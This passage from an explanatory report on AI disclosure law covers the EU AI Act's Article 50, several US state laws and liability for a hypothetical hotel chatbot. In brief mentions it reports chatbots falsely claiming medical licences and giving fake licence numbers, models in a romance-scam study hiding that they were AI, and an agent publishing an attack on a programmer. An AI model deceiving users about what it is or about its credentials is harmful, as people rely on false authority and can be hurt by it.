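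Character.AI declined to comment on Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but told the Associated Press that it uses disclaimers to inform users that characters are not real people, that everything they say is fiction and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*). Kentucky had sued the company in January.

The disclaimers address only part of the complaint. They may show that users had reason to know Emilie was software, but Pennsylvania also objects that the software claimed to have a medical licence. People can know that an app is software and still think a medical authority has approved it. The company can reasonably reply that anyone who picks a character described as their psychiatrist has chosen to take part in a fiction. That reply is weaker when a user steps outside the story to ask whether the licence is real and the chatbot says it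 is.

Other services had the same problem. For *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026), a reporter from the news organisation Spotlight PA looked for ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, described symptoms to doctor characters and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The reporter chose doctor characters, or created them where necessary, so the test shows what these services allow, not how often ordinary users hear such claims.

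A Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI says that, unlike Riehl, he relied on what ChatGPT told him. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. If the case goes to judgment, the court may have to decide how much general warnings count against a user who was harmed.

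### Europe's duty to disclose

The European Union has made disclosure a general duty. When an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 of the EU AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires the provider to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market.

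A law that amended the Act in July 2026 postponed other obligations but not this one. It gave existing systems extra time, until 2 December 2026, only for the separate requirement to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads Article 50, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

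The duty to disclose a chatbot falls on its provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A hotel that builds its own bot is the provider, but one that buys a finished chat service is usually only the deployer, and the software company has to build in the notice. The company fined for hiding that Maya is a chatbot may therefore not be the one that owes the guest a refund.

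The European Commission rejects notice given only in the terms and conditions or through a vague word such as "assistant". The "intelligent customer service" that phoned Chinese truck drivers might also be too vague a description. The Commission also rejects a general statement that a website's services use AI. This is sensible, because a general notice casts doubt on every message, as in the email experiments.

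One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to become attached. It names complaints handling as one such setting, so a hotel bot handling refund disputes might need to identify itself more than once. It also names companion apps, where some researchers fear that reminders could do harm. A bot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. The models in the romance-scam study would fail this requirement because they never disclosed that they were AI when asked in the researchers' test.

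#### Drafts and agents

The rules are less clear for messages that people and AI write together. Article 50(1) does not cover a support worker who uses AI to help write replies. If a service mixes human and AI messages, it must disclose the AI ones unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them. It must still disclose them if a human could have reviewed them but did not.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a proper review. A company could avoid the notice by having an employee approve the bot's drafts before they reach the guest, but an employee with three seconds per draft can hardly review them properly. Under a weak standard, companies could avoid disclosure by hiring someone to take the blame.

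The European Commission says that AI agents that book, negotiate or write on someone's behalf should disclose whom they act for, as well as that they are AI. Under such a rule, the agent that published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh would have had to name its operator, which would have spared him a week of not knowing whom to hold accountable. However, Article 50(1) itself mentions only disclosing that people are dealing with an AI, so a court might not accept the additional requirement.

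None of this covers a human who poses as an AI. The contractors who placed calls for Meta's Muse agent were not AI systems, so Article 50(1) would not have required anyone to tell the tester about them. Other laws, such as those on privacy or misleading business practices, might still apply.

#### When AI is "obvious"

A provider can leave out the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt", and expects the provider to show that it applies. Examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. The exception does not cover a helpdesk bot whose replies people may mistake for a human's.

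General knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough for the exception to apply, which fits the finding that even people who use AI rarely suspect it unprompted. But the exception may be too narrow for some plain chatbots, such as the unlabelled one that almost everyone recognised in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A public service would still need a notice if its users included children or others less likely to recognise a chatbot. That seems reasonable, since a one-line notice is easy to add and the people who need it are the most likely to be fooled.

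#### Fines and their limits

A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A hotel company with a turnover of €2 million that built its own bot would therefore pay at most €60,000. If hiding the bot earned it an extra €10,000 a year, the expected fine would exceed that gain only if the yearly chance of the maximum fine was above one in six.

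Anyone can complain to the authorities, but people who never realise they dealt with a bot will not. The companies with the most convincing bots may therefore be the least likely to be fined, unless inspectors test support chats themselves.

The European Commission states that complying with Article 50 does not show that the use of a system is lawful, and that consumer protection law still applies, including its ban on misleading customers. If Maya clearly identifies itself as an AI and then promises a guest a refund that does not exist, the disclosure prevents a fine under Article 50(1), but the hotel may still have misled the guest.

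### Narrower duties in American states

American states have mostly required disclosure for particular uses. California's Senate Bill 1001 of 2018 bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a purchase or a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under that law. A hotel that hid Maya's identity but meant the answers to be accurate might not break the law either, because the ban also requires an intent to deceive people about the content.

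California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the companion for a human. This condition works much like Europe's exception for obvious cases. The California law does not cover bots that companies use only for customer service. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues.

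Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which the state amended in 2025, comes closer to Maya's case. A business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose that use if a customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals, such as doctors, must disclose it unprompted in high-risk interactions, including those involving medical or financial advice.

| Law, as passed or amended by 2025 | When it requires a notice | Sanction | Covers a hotel's support bot? |
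|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots | If the user of the bot intends to deceive people about a sale or a vote | None of its own; the state can use its general law on unfair competition | Only with that intent |
| California, companions | If a reasonable person would be misled | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No |
| New York, companions | At the start and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
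| Utah, consumer AI | If a customer clearly asks | Up to $2,500 per violation | Yes |

Utah separates the duty to disclose from liability for what the AI does. A business is safe from enforcement of the disclosure rule if its AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout. But a business that breaks one of the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The hotel could avoid a fine for non-disclosure by labelling Maya as an AI, but it could not blame the software if it were accused of deceiving customers. Rivers reached a similar conclusion in Canada without a special statute.

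Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, developers and deployers each bear fault in proportion to their share of it. The rule applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law when automated technology materially influenced an important decision. If a hiring system unlawfully screened out older applicants, for example, a court could divide the fault between the company that built it and the employer that used it. The rule would not help Maya's guest, whose complaint is not about discrimination.

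### Does disclosure just shift the loss to the customer?

Critics of disclosure can argue that a notice mainly protects the company. It costs almost nothing, leaves the bot as unreliable as before, and lets the company blame anyone who believed it. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support, because a warning reduced trust more clearly than it reduced reliance. If hotel guests react the same way, they will rely on Maya as before and have a weaker claim afterwards. Some mock jurors already shifted an AI's share of the blame to the victim.

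A notice can shift the loss to the customer only where the claim depends on reasonable reliance, and even then it may not. The warning in the Georgia case worked because it gave Riehl good reason to check and he did check. Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following a link in the chatbot's answer, but Rivers still thought it reasonable to believe the chatbot. Telling the guest only that Maya is an AI would probably give the hotel a weaker defense than Air Canada had with that link, because it would not tell the guest that the promise was wrong or where to find the real rule.

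Making customers check everything can also cost more than it saves. In the earlier example, the hotel's bot made 200 false promises worth $150 each in 10,000 chats a month. If every guest spent $5 worth of time checking, they would spend $50,000 to avoid $30,000 in losses, whereas the hotel could prevent half of those losses by spending $5,000 on checks. A law that lets the hotel rely on a general warning leaves the checking to guests, for whom it is more expensive.

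A specific warning can make it fairer to expect guests to check what a bot tells them. If Maya, the hotel's bot, promised a refund but added "I can't approve refunds, so this needs confirmation from our office," only the few guests who received such a promise would have to check, and they would know how. But a hotel that can make its bot add this sentence can probably also stop it from promising refunds.

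Holding companies less responsible for bots than for clerks would also reward them for replacing clerks. A hotel is normally liable when a clerk misstates the refund rules in the course of the job. If labeling a bot as AI freed the hotel from that liability, the bot would be cheaper partly because guests would pay for its mistakes. This argument is strongest for a bot that speaks for one company about its own services. It is weaker for a general tool such as ChatGPT, which answers questions about almost anything and whose developer cannot check its answers on every subject.

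### Whether the laws work, and the right to reach a human

Researchers could measure compliance fairly easily by contacting a random sample of support services, recording whether a notice appears, and then asking whether they are talking to a human. Surveys are less useful because customers misremember notices.

It is harder to measure whether a disclosure law leaves customers better off. Europe's disclosure duty began on the same day in every member state, so researchers can't compare countries that had it with neighbours that did not. They could compare a company's European customers with its customers elsewhere, before and after August 2026, if the company shared its records. As in the field experiments, sales figures would not be enough, so the records would also have to show complaints, cancellations and refunds.

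New York City has considered a right to reach a human, which could help customers get a bot's mistakes corrected. A notice tells customers that they are dealing with a bot but doesn't correct its mistakes. In the earlier comparison of a clerk and an equally accurate chatbot, customers did better with the clerk because more of the clerk's mistakes got corrected. Customers with access to a human could get that benefit even if they never wondered who wrote the first answer.

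The human must be able to fix the problem, however. Moffatt spoke to one Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking and later corresponded with another, who admitted the chatbot's error. Neither gave Moffatt the refund, which required a tribunal case and took 15 months.
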